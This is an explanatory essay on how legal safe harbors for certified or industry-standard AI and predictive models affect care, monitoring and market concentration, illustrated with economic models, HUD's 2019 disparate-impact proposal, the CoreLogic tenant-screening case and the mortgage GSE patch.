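# Legal Safe Harbors for Certified and Industry-Standard AI Models: What They Do to Incentives

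## How a safe harbor for a model works and what it may do to incentives

A legal safe harbor is a rule that reduces or removes liability for anyone who meets a condition fixed in advance. Some laws and bills give an organization some protection from lawsuits if the predictive model or AI system it used was certified by a public or private body, or was standard in its industry. Supporters expect the protection to bring well-tested tools into use faster. Critics expect it to make users less careful and to push them toward the same few models.

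Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software company and uses it to reject applicants who would have repaid. Or suppose a hospital buys a model that flags patients at risk of sepsis, and the model fails to flag a patient, who dies. Up to three organizations contributed to the harm. The developer built the model. The deployer (the lender or the hospital) chose it and acted on its output. A certifier may have examined it and certified that it met a standard.

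Who is liable for harm depends partly on the liability rule. A negligence rule requires the victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the defendant pay however careful it was. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software and AI systems. American law is less settled, and interested parties disagree about where it should go. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes comments from several of them. The AI developer Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customizable AI tools to businesses, put the responsibility on the customer who decides how to use them.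 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, objected to placing all liability on auditors, who may not be able to spot new kinds of risk, and wanted developers, deployers and auditors to share it.

### Forms of protection

At the weak end, compliance with a standard counts only as evidence of care. The hospital may tell the jury that its model was certified, and the jury decides how much weight to give that fact. This is the ordinary American rule for safety standards. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, observed that meeting regulatory requirements does not generally make a firm immune. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, wrote that no court then accepted compliance as a complete defense to negligence. *The Use of Independent Standards*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think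 tank in Michigan, attributes the courts' reluctance to a worry that producers who know standard methods protect them may stop looking for safer ones.

A rebuttable presumption is stronger. The court must conclude that the deployer took reasonable care unless the victim produces evidence to the contrary, so the deployer's protection depends heavily on what evidence is enough. ALEC's *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, requires the plaintiff to clearly show that the regulations were wholly inadequate to protect the public from the harm in question, unless the company misbehaved during the regulatory process. Applied to a certified AI model, a test like that would force the victim to challenge the standard itself, which costs far more than showing that one hospital ignored its own error reports.

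An affirmative defense defeats the claim if the defendant proves a stated fact, such as that it used a certified model for the model's intended purpose. The defense is weaker than a presumption in one respect, because the defendant bears the burden of proof. But once the defendant has met that burden, the victim's evidence of carelessness no longer matters. Immunity goes further and bars the claim outright. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can bar a whole class of injury claims in every state at once, and no state legislature can restore them.

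The ranking is rough because two details of a rule's drafting can matter more than its label. The first is whom the rule protects, since a rule that protects the deployer may leave the developer exposed to liability, or the reverse. The second is what the rule requires in return for protection. If the model only has to be certified or used by most of the industry, a deployer can meet the condition on the day of purchase. A rule may instead require the deployer to check outputs, keep records and fix failures for as long as the model runs.

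A safe harbor also differs from a contract in which the developer promises to pay the deployer's damages. Microsoft made such a promise in 2023 to paying customers who face copyright suits over the output of its AI software. Under that arrangement the injured party still collects damages, which Microsoft pays, whereas a safe harbor may leave the injured party unable to collect from anyone.

### The case for protection

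A credit union or a rural hospital usually cannot inspect the model it buys, because it has no staff for the job and developers tend to keep training data and design secret. Holding such a deployer liable for a flaw it could not have found costs it money without making anyone safer. The developer sees failures across all its customers and can fix a fault once for all of them, so it can often prevent harm more cheaply. A safe harbor for deployers would leave the developer responsible for preventing harm, provided victims can still sue the developer.

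Legal uncertainty may also keep companies from using helpful tools. A trade association for information managers told NTIA that insurers had long had AI that could analyze crash images, but that companies had been afraid to use it because of the potential liability. This is one association's account and doesn't show how common the fear is, but a credible theory supports the concern.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) sets out the fullest formal case for safe harbors. In its model, courts make mistakes and sometimes hold a safe firm liable for omitting a precaution it did not need. Some safe firms therefore stay out of the business. If the business would have benefited society more than it benefited the firm, and the government cannot subsidize it, society may gain from having a regulator assess firms in advance and shield from liability those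 it classes as safe. The regulator also makes mistakes, so it shields some unsafe firms too.

How much protection a safe harbor should give depends on those misclassified firms. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that full immunity is best only where the activity is worth having even if unsafe firms take no precautions. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages but not eliminate them, because a small remaining liability drives out some unsafe firms and leaves the safe ones in business. They suggest that vaccines and drugs might qualify for full immunity, and that airplane maintenance does not. Their argument also depends on the regulator being good enough at telling safe firms from unsafe ones, since sorting by a poor regulator adds nothing.

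Legal protection can also encourage developers to seek certification. Getting a voluntary certificate costs money and means letting outsiders look for flaws, so developers want something in return. A legal shield is a reward the government can offer without spending money. But the reward is only as large as the liability it removes, so a safe harbor won't attract developers who don't expect to be sued.

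Few of those who wrote to NTIA discussed safe harbors. Some doubted that companies should have one for harms their AI systems cause. Several others supported a different proposal, a safe harbor for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

### Moral hazard, concentration and shared failure

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurance is the textbook case. A policy memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, lists the ways insurers counter it: deductibles, premiums that rise after a bad record, and contract terms that let the insurer inspect. Under a safe harbor, the loss stays with the victim, such as a rejected borrower or a patient, who can do none of these things. Unless the legislature writes something equivalent into the safe harbor's conditions, nothing penalizes the deployer for carelessness.

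The memo also warns that insured AI companies may shift effort toward controls that are easy to display but have little to do with the hazard. Certification encourages the same shift because it rewards whatever the certifier examines. In its comment to NTIA, The Future Society used the term "liability-washing" for one version of this, in which companies commission an outside audit to escape liability.

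The second worry is market concentration. If only a few models carry protection, deployers have a reason to buy them that is unrelated to quality. A condition based on industry standards is also circular, because a model qualifies by being widely used and the protection then attracts more users. A new model starts without protection, which puts it at a disadvantage even if it is better.

Concentration can lead to correlated failure, in which many users fail at the same time or on the same cases. For example, lenders that rely on one model may all reject the same applicant for the same bad reason. Less vigilance makes this worse, because a flaw in a widely used model lasts longer if every deployer has stopped checking for it.

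### A worked example

Some invented figures show how the incentive changes. A deployer uses a certified model that, without monitoring, causes $2 million of harm a year to other people. Monitoring costs $300,000 a year, halves the harm and satisfies the deployer's duty of care, so a deployer that monitors owes nothing under negligence. If the deployer doesn't monitor, victims win 40% of the time, and its expected liability is $800,000 a year. The deployer therefore monitors, because monitoring costs less than the expected liability.

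| Legal rule | Expected liability without monitoring | Cost of monitoring | What the deployer does | Harm plus monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | $800,000 | $300,000 | Monitors | $1.3 million |
| Presumption of care (victims win 10%) | $200,000 | $300,000 | Stops monitoring | $2 million |
| Full immunity | $0 | $300,000 | Stops monitoring | $2 million |
| Immunity only for deployers that monitor | $800,000 | $300,000 | Monitors | $1.3 million |

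The presumption leaves victims some chance of winning, but the deployer still stops monitoring. Stopping saves the deployer money once that chance falls below 15%, the point where expected liability equals the $300,000 cost of monitoring. Here the deployer saves $100,000 a year by stopping, but the combined cost of harm and monitoring rises by $700,000.

A safe harbor conditional on monitoring produces the same behavior as an ordinary negligence rule, but it also protects deployers that monitor from court error. Suppose courts wrongly found such deployers negligent one time in five. A deployer that monitors would then face $200,000 of expected liability on the $1 million of harm that remains despite monitoring. The safe harbor removes that risk, which strengthens the reason to monitor.

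Full immunity also changes which model the deployer chooses. A rival developer offers an uncertified model that causes $1.5 million of harm without monitoring. With a 40% chance of being held liable, the deployer would expect to pay $600,000 for that harm. The certified model causes $500,000 more harm, but the deployer picks it because immunity removes the liability. Monitoring the uncertified model would lower its cost to the deployer to $300,000, but the rival would still have to undercut the certified model's price by more than $300,000 a year to win the sale.

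Even without a safe harbor, negligence law would do little to favor the safer rival, because a deployer that monitors spends $300,000 whichever of the two models it uses. Liability favors the safer model only if courts treat the choice of model as part of reasonable care, or if the deployer is strictly liable. Otherwise the deployer is indifferent between the models, and immunity gives it a reason to choose the less safe one.

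All this assumes that the deployer cares only about money, can pay any damages, has no insurance and knows the odds. It also assumes that damages equal the harm, that the two models have the same price, and that monitoring costs the same and works equally well on both. Reputation could change the result. Even under full immunity, the deployer would monitor if each dollar of harm cost it more than 30 cents in lost business, because monitoring prevents $1 million of harm for $300,000.

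The example also assumes, less fairly, that certification does not make the model safer. If certification reduced the model's unmonitored harm to below $1.3 million, certification with full immunity and no monitoring would be better than the original arrangement. Certification without immunity would be better still, if developers would accept it. If the harm fell below $600,000, monitoring would no longer be worth its cost to anybody. Under Schwartzstein and Shleifer's separate test, full immunity is justified only if the deployer's use of the model benefits society by more than the $2 million of harm the model does when unmonitored. If it doesn't, there may still be a case for reduced damages.

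### Liability, regulation and the division of responsibility

The example took the certifier's standard as given. How strict that standard should be depends on whether a deployer who meets it can still be held liable. Economists studied this question long before AI, but they deduced their answers from assumptions and did not measure how any deployer behaves.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) starts from the weaknesses of regulation and liability. A regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all. Firms know their own risks, but they do not expect to pay for all the harm they cause, because some victims never sue and some firms cannot pay in full. A firm that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), and the accident does harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.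 The firm instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the firm spends too little on care.

Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with liability and setting the standard lower than it would be under regulation alone. In the numerical example of his 1983 working paper, firms differ in the harm they could do, from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. When firms also face liability, with a 90% chance of suit and $80,000 of assets each, the best standard drops to $70. It binds only the firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. The others spend more than $70 because they fear a lawsuit.

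A safe harbor removes that fear of liability, so if spending $70 gave firms immunity, none would spend more. By Shavell's formula, a firm capable of $100,000 of harm would cut its spending from about $89 to $70, and its chance of an accident would rise from 1 in 7,200 to roughly 1 in 1,100. A legislature therefore needs a stricter standard if compliance confers immunity than if liability stays in place. In the example, it would have to return to $86.12, which is more than low-risk firms should spend and less than dangerous ones should.

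In the same model, a safe harbor would do little harm where liability is already weak. With a 50% chance of suit and $60,000 of assets, liability is so weak that Shavell finds regulation alone does as well as the two together. Liability may be similarly weak for some uses of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that a victim of discrimination may not know that an AI system played a part in the decision.

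Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar recommendation from a different defect of liability, which is that a firm cannot be sure how much care a court will demand. Extra care then both prevents accidents and lowers the chance that a court will find the firm's care inadequate. If the uncertainty is small, a little more care greatly lowers that chance, so firms take too much care. If the uncertainty is large, a little more care barely lowers it, so firms take too little. A minimum standard helps when firms take too little care, and the best minimum is below the ideal level of care because liability still pushes firms above the minimum. A minimum makes matters worse when firms are already too cautious. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) called the argument a conjecture and completed it with a mild extra assumption.

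The example given of large uncertainty was genetic engineering, a new technology, and AI looks similar. That would favor a minimum standard for AI, with firms that meet it still open to liability. The better argument for a safe harbor is that some firms are over-cautious, and a firm that knows exactly how much care is enough has no reason to spend more. But the standard then has to be set at the ideal level of care. If a certifier set it lower, expecting the courts to require more, firms would take only that lower level of care.

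In both of these models, a single firm chooses how much care to take. A purchased AI model involves both a developer and a user, and a rule that keeps one careful can make the other less careful. De Chiara and colleagues study a case in which an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, asks an AI system whether to take a risky step. The system sometimes hallucinates, meaning it gives a plausible answer with no sound basis. The expert can pay to check the answer, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can invest in making the system more reliable, but the expert cannot see how much it has invested.

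If the expert (the "operator") is liable, the expert checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for a quality that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but experts tend to check too little. Some experts with a reputation to protect may instead check more than they should, or avoid the system because they know they would not check it.

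De Chiara and colleagues weigh these effects by the combined profits of developer and operator, which match social welfare when damages fully compensate victims. They find that operator liability can do better than developer liability only if it induces worthwhile checking, which happens in a middle range of reliability. In their illustrative example, a liable expert checks a go-ahead from the system when it is reliable between roughly 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the expert does not take the risky step at all, and above it the expert trusts the system. Once a system is good enough that no one would check it anyway, liability does more good on the developer, where it at least encourages further improvement, so the best rule may change as the technology gets better.

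They also examine a rule close to the conditional safe harbor in the worked example, under which the operator is liable unless it checked the output, in which case the developer is liable. This rule beats plain operator liability in many cases, but it has drawbacks. Experts check too often, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer, and they must be able to prove that they checked. If a court cannot verify what the check found, an expert with little reputation at stake may find a hallucination and proceed anyway, leaving the developer liable. Where the system is reliable enough that experts stop checking, the developer escapes liability and has no reason to invest.

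The worst case in the model is when neither party is liable. Only reputation then restrains the expert, and the developer invests nothing. A shield for deployers is therefore much easier to defend if victims can still recover damages from the developer. A safe harbor that covers both parties has to rely on the certifier to do everything that liability did.

Certification might do more good without a safe harbor. De Chiara and colleagues show that if everyone can observe how reliable a system is, operator liability alone produces both the right investment and the right amount of checking, because the developer can charge for reliability. Certifiers could make reliability observable by publishing accurate test results, though accuracy is harder to count on when developers pay the certifiers.

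## The US housing department's 2019 defense for industry-standard models

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to protect landlords, lenders and insurers from some discrimination claims if the model they used was standard in their industry, partly because victims could sue the developer instead. HUD dropped the defense before it took effect, so there is no record of how it would have affected behavior. But HUD explained its reasoning in some detail, and a later lawsuit over tenant-screening software tests its main assumption.

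### Disparate impact and the 2013 test

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that hurts a protected group more than others can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm, unless there is a good enough justification for the practice. For example, a lender that rejects everyone who has changed jobs in the past three years may have to defend that policy in court if it rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, even if the lender never thought about race.

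A 2013 HUD rule set out what each side must prove in a discriminatory-effect case, and HUD (2019) restated the test in its proposal. The plaintiff must first prove that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove, with evidence rather than a hypothetical justification, that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a different practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

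The search for an alternative matters for predictive models because a developer can often build several that predict default about equally well but reject different people. Under the 2013 test, a lender has a reason to look for the least discriminatory one before a plaintiff does.

In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But it required them to identify a specific policy and show a robust causal link between it and the disparity, so that defendants are not held liable for disparities they did not create. The Court worried that businesses would otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. HUD presented its 2019 proposal as a way to bring its 2013 rule into line with this decision, though some earlier commenters thought the rule already complied.

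### The three model defenses

The proposal would have made disparate-impact claims harder to bring against anyone. Before getting access to the defendant's records, a plaintiff would have had to plead facts supporting five elements, including that the policy was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary". The defendant would no longer have had to prove that its policy was necessary, only to produce evidence of a valid interest. The plaintiff would then have had to prove that an alternative worked equally well without materially greater cost.

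A defendant whose challenged policy was a model had three additional defenses, any one of which was complete. Commenters had asked HUD for a safe harbor for complex models, and HUD agreed that such models could extend credit to underserved communities. It denied that it was creating a special exemption, reasoning that a defendant who proved one of the defenses had shown that its use of the model did not cause the disparity.

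To use the inputs defense, the defendant lists the material factors in the model and shows that none of them relies in any material part on a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait. (A proxy is information that stands in for other information, as a zip code can stand in for race.) The defendant must also show that the model predicts credit risk or serves a similar valid objective. HUD described this as taking the model apart piece by piece. A plaintiff could respond by finding a flaw in the analysis, such as a factor that does correlate with a protected trait.

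The expert-review defense required much the same showing, but from a neutral third party, who had to analyze the model and conclude that it was empirically derived, statistically sound and accurate, and that its factors were not close proxies for protected classes. This amounted to private certification. The proposed rule did not define neutrality or specify whether the defendant could pay the expert, although a plaintiff could try to show that the expert was biased or the review incomplete.

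The industry-standard defense would have required far less. The defendant would have had to show that the model came from a recognized third party that determines industry standards, that the defendant did not choose the inputs or methods, and that it used the model as the third party intended. It would not have had to show that the model was accurate or free of proxies, or that anyone had reviewed it. A plaintiff could have defeated the defense by proving that the defendant had misused the model or used it in an unusual way, but not by proving that the model itself discriminated.

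### HUD's reasons

One of HUD's reasons for the industry-standard defense was fairness to the deployer. A landlord or lender may not know what factors a model uses or why the developer chose them, and so may be unable to defend the model even when its rationale is sound. HUD compared this to a company having no discretion because a law dictates its actions.

HUD also argued that suits against deployers fix too little, because winning against one lender removes the model only from that lender, while winning against the developer removes the discriminatory effect from the whole industry.

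The fairness argument is a good one for a small credit union, but a lender can notice whom it rejects without seeing inside the model. The comparison with legal compulsion is even weaker, because most companies can choose their software but not which laws to obey. That choice is narrow in some markets, as with the underwriting software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy many American home loans.

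A judgment against a single lender would do more than the argument about fixing the whole industry implies. Every other lender that uses the model would learn that it could be sued next, and many would press the developer for changes. Suing the developer is more direct, but it works only if the plaintiff can win.

HUD had been much more skeptical of safe harbors in 2016, when it refused insurers' request for exemptions from disparate-impact claims. It said it was "practically impossible" to define an insurance safe harbor precisely enough to avoid disputes in each case over its scope, and it preferred to judge each practice on its facts.

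That objection rested partly on the variety of state insurance laws, which is not a problem for models in general, but drawing a boundary is still difficult. A court applying the industry-standard defense would have had to decide who counts as a recognized third party, whether that party determines industry standards or just sells a lot of software, and what use it intended. HUD asked for comments on whether to define terms such as "algorithmic model" and "material part", but did not mention any of these three questions. HUD could have prevented most such disputes by publishing a list of qualifying models, but it would then have had to decide which models to include.

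Some commenters also told HUD that only Congress could create safe harbors under the Fair Housing Act, as it had already done for certain ways of selecting tenants.

### How harmless inputs can combine into a proxy

Digital-rights and consumer groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, opposed the model defenses. One objection was that checking inputs one at a time cannot show whether a model discriminates, because inputs that reveal nothing on their own may reveal a great deal when combined.

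Suppose that 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans in a town divided by a river. Most of group B lives in old buildings on the east bank or new buildings on the west bank. Most of group A lives in the other buildings.

| Applicant's home | Group A | Group B | Share who would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| East bank, old building | 25 | 225 | 10.8% |
| East bank, new building | 225 | 25 | 9.2% |
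| West bank, old building | 225 | 25 | 9.2% |
| West bank, new building | 25 | 225 | 10.8% |

A lender can't infer an applicant's group from which bank of the river the applicant lives on, because each bank has 250 applicants from each group. The age of the building alone doesn't help either. But anyone who knows both facts can guess the group correctly 90% of the time.

The real cause of default in this town is unstable income. It affects 120 applicants in group B and 80 in group A, and 30% of them would default, compared with 5% of everyone else. The model has no data on income, so it relies on the weak correlation between income and the housing data. If the lender rejects every category with a default rate above 10%, it turns away 90% of group B and 10% of group A.

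This lender would have a good chance with the inputs defense, because neither factor correlates with group membership and the model predicts default, though only slightly. The plaintiff could argue that the combination of bank and building age is itself a factor, but HUD describes examining the model piece by piece, which favors the lender.

Under the 2013 test, the plaintiff could propose that the lender ask about income instead. Rejecting the 200 applicants with unstable incomes would turn away 24% of group B and 16% of group A. The lender would also do better, avoiding 60 defaults rather than 54 and refusing 140 people who would have repaid rather than 446.

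More commonly, a model has hundreds of inputs, each weakly correlated with race. None of them would count as a close proxy, but together they may predict an applicant's race quite well.

The 2013 test lets a lender keep a factor that correlates with race if the lender can justify it, unless the plaintiff proves that something less discriminatory would serve the same purpose. The test therefore allows for lenders' reasonable point that almost anything useful for predicting repayment correlates with race to some degree in a country where income and wealth do, and that a ban on all correlation would leave them with no model. Industry commenters also told HUD that disparate-impact claims distort risk-based prices and could make credit and insurance harder to get.

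### The reward for not testing

Critics also objected that the defenses would reward lenders for not testing their models. Under the industry-standard defense, for example, a lender that bought a standard model and used it as directed could not have improved its legal position by testing the model for discrimination.

Testing could even have made that position worse. Suppose the lender in the river town finds that its model rejects nine-tenths of group B, and it reweights the inputs to correct this. The lender has now determined part of the model's method and may no longer be using the model as the developer intended, so a plaintiff could argue that it lost the defense by fixing the problem. Acting on what monitoring revealed could therefore expose the deployer to liability, whereas in the earlier example of full immunity, monitoring merely stopped being worth its cost.

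The proposal also said that nothing in HUD's rules required or encouraged companies to collect data on race and other protected traits, and that nobody could hold the absence of such data against them. HUD wanted to avoid quotas. But without such data, or at least estimates, a lender can't measure how often its model rejects people in each protected group.

Some lenders would have tested anyway, to protect their reputations or to find good customers the model was turning away. The lender in the river town loses 306 more good borrowers with its housing model than it would by asking about income. That is a strong commercial reason to switch, but the lender can't know about it until it looks for the alternative.

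### Whether victims can sue the developer

The industry-standard defense assumes that someone can sue the developer and win. The federal appeals court ruling in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2d Cir. 2026) shows how difficult that can be.

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, checked his background with CrimSAFE, a screening product made by CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE reported that it found a record, and WinnResidential rejected him. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which never led to a conviction. Mikhail could not move in until June 2017, after Arroyo had complained to a state commission.

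WinnResidential told the commission that it didn't know the facts behind the record because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. But in its rejection letter, it had written that CoreLogic did not make the decision. Arroyo settled with WinnResidential, and in 2018 she and the nonprofit Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic. They argued that rejecting people for criminal records disproportionately affects Hispanic and Black applicants.

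The trial court ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. The federal government, with HUD lawyers on its team, sided with Arroyo on appeal in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. In February 2026 the Second Circuit agreed with her that the Act excludes no class of defendant, so a company that merely supplies software can be liable. But it held that the plaintiff must prove that the company directly caused the loss of housing, and that foreseeing the loss is not enough. The court ruled against Arroyo because CoreLogic was too far removed from the result. WinnResidential had decided which offenses counted, how far back to search, which employees could see the full record and whether to reject the applicant.

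This weakens HUD's reasoning less than it first seems to. WinnResidential set the criteria itself, so it probably could not have used the industry-standard defense, and Arroyo could still have held the landlord responsible. A product that gives every landlord the same fixed score would be a problem. A landlord could claim the defense because it chose none of the inputs, and the developer could argue that the landlord made the final decision. If both arguments succeeded, the applicant could not recover from either of them, and De Chiara and colleagues found that incentives are weakest in that situation.

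A court might not accept both arguments. The Second Circuit recognized that a company can be responsible for someone else's decision when the decision-maker exercises no independent judgment, and a landlord who automatically follows a score exercises almost none. Developers can easily reduce this risk, however. CrimSAFE's default message told landlords to check that the records applied and to follow their own policies. The court counted the message in CoreLogic's favor, even though the leasing agent who dealt with Arroyo had not followed it and could not see the full record.

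The court also dismissed the Fair Housing Center's own claim, ruling that an advocacy group can't sue just because it has spent money opposing a company's practices. That makes it less likely that one lawsuit could fix a whole industry, as HUD hoped, since such a suit needs statistical evidence and years of legal work, which few rejected tenants can pay for. A nonprofit can still help an individual to sue, as this one did, but Arroyo's case took almost eight years. The ruling binds federal courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, so developers may fare differently elsewhere.

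### From the 2020 rule to the retreat from disparate impact

HUD later counted about 45,758 comments on the 2019 proposal (HUD, 2026). Its final rule, published in September 2020, left out the three model defenses. HUD explained that the law on algorithms and machine learning was still developing and that it would be premature to address them directly. The rule included a more general defense for practices that predict an outcome, as long as the outcome did not fall more heavily on a protected group. A plaintiff could overcome that defense by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

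The final rule still made disparate-impact claims harder to win, and civil rights groups challenged it. ACLU (2020) announced one lawsuit in October. In another case that month, a federal court in Massachusetts suspended the rule before it took effect. HUD (2023) then reinstated the 2013 test.

Since 2025 the federal government has turned against disparate impact as a whole. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to eliminate it as far as possible. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the subject to the courts, which no longer defer to agencies' readings of the law after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide these claims without any test from HUD. The claims would survive because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing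 Act itself allows them.

Enforcement can weaken even if the law doesn't change. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD has revoked earlier guidance and now prioritizes claims of intentional discrimination. American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance* reports that Democratic state attorneys general have sued HUD over its new guidance, arguing that it also threatens HUD's practice of referring complaints to states with broader laws.

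The change has gone further for other kinds of credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers car loans and credit cards as well as mortgages, and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, recognized disparate impact for decades. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended that with a final rule in April 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, but the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

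Fair-housing groups sued the bureau in May (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). Democracy Forward also lists BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination, as plaintiffs. The rule affects the firms lenders hire for such checks, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. BLDS and SolasAI have money at stake, so they are hardly neutral, but their decision to sue suggests that they expect lenders to buy less testing once the liability is gone, as critics of HUD's 2019 proposal would have predicted.

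The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and written arguments are scheduled to continue until January 12, 2027. The publication expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well decide that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never allowed disparate-impact claims.

Unlike a safe harbor, the CFPB's change protects all lenders, whatever models they use. It therefore gives them no reason to prefer an industry-standard model to a better rival, whereas HUD's 2019 defense would have. But it removes the same reason to look for less discriminatory models that HUD's defense would have removed, and it does so for lenders that build their own models as well as those that buy them.

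Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders to keep analyzing disparate impact because they remain liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA 2026). A lender that uses one model nationwide may therefore still have to test it to satisfy the strictest state in which it lends.

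## The mortgage safe harbor and the underwriting software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

HUD's defense for industry-standard models never took effect, but American mortgage lenders had a similar safe harbor from 2014. A lender could protect itself from a new kind of lawsuit by making a loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac was willing to buy, and it usually checked whether they would by running the application through their software. RealTrends' *HUD Proposal Raising the Bar for Housing Discrimination Claims* (2019) cited the same software as an example of what HUD's defense would have covered. Economists and the CFPB could measure how lenders responded to the mortgage safe harbor.

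### The duty to check and the qualified mortgage

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to determine, reasonably and in good faith, from verified information, that a borrower can repay. The CFPB's rule implementing this duty took effect in January 2014 and lists eight factors that lenders must consider, including income, employment, other debts and credit history. A borrower can sue over a violation within three years, and a borrower facing foreclosure can raise it as a defense at any time.

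Lenders can't be sure what a court will find reasonable, so Congress also created the qualified mortgage, a lower-risk loan that the law presumes to satisfy the duty. Under the original rule, a qualified mortgage could not last more than 30 years or allow interest-only payments, and in most cases its points and fees could not exceed 3% of the loan. The borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, could not be more than 43% of monthly income.

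The strength of the presumption depends on the loan's interest rate. Most qualified mortgages get the safe harbor, a conclusive presumption that defeats the borrower's claim once the lender shows that the loan qualifies. If the rate on a first mortgage is at least 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark for low-risk borrowers, the presumption is rebuttable, so the borrower can still try to prove that the lender did not reasonably assess their ability to repay. Riskier borrowers usually pay higher rates, so they keep more of their right to sue.

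Under both versions, the lender must still verify income and debts. In that respect the rule is closer to the conditional immunity in the worked example than to full immunity. But the lender only has to check the borrower when it makes the loan. It doesn't have to check later whether its method of choosing borrowers works.

### How software approval became legal protection

The CFPB worried that the 43% limit would cut off credit while the housing market was still fragile, so it added a temporary exception for loans eligible for purchase or guarantee by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The industry called this exception the GSE patch, after "government-sponsored enterprise", the legal term for the two companies.

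To use the patch, a lender typically entered the borrower's income, debts and credit history into Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's equivalent. The software applied the company's own underwriting rules and reported whether the loan was eligible. An eligible loan was a qualified mortgage if the data were accurate and the loan had none of the prohibited features, even if the borrower's debt payments took up more than 43% of income. The lender was then in the safe harbor unless the loan was higher-priced. The lender did not have to sell the loan to either company.

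Lenders using the patch could also avoid Appendix Q, the CFPB's instructions for calculating income and debt, which many of them found ambiguous. Appendix Q was 11 pages long. Fannie Mae's guidance on the same subjects took up 108 pages and Freddie Mac's 125, according to the CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019). Both companies updated their guidance regularly.

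A draft of the CFPB's rule said that lenders could look to widely accepted underwriting standards when judging ability to repay. The bureau dropped that language because it feared that lenders would concentrate on the standards instead of making reasonable judgments, and that innovation would suffer. The patch nevertheless gave special legal status to a narrower set of standards, those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

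It also allowed those companies to change which loans had legal protection nationwide by updating their software, without any change to the CFPB's rule. In July 2017 Fannie Mae relaxed its conditions for borrowers whose debt payments took up between 45% and 50% of income. Loans above 45% rose from 6% of its purchases in June to 19% in December. The increase was larger than expected, and Fannie Mae tightened its criteria in March 2018.

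Fannie Mae had a reason to correct its mistake because it guarantees the loans it buys and loses money when borrowers default. A certifier that only collects fees from developers would have less reason to correct its own mistakes.

### Reliance on the patch

The CFPB expected the patch to matter less as the market recovered and lenders developed their own ways of assessing borrowers. Instead, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's share of conventional home-purchase loans of up to $417,000 rose from 69% in 2013 to 71% in 2017. (Conventional loans are those that no government agency insures or guarantees.) Many of these loans would have qualified without the patch, but a growing share would not have. In early 2018, 29% of Fannie Mae's loans and 21% of Freddie Mac's were above the 43% limit, up from 13% and 14% in 2013.

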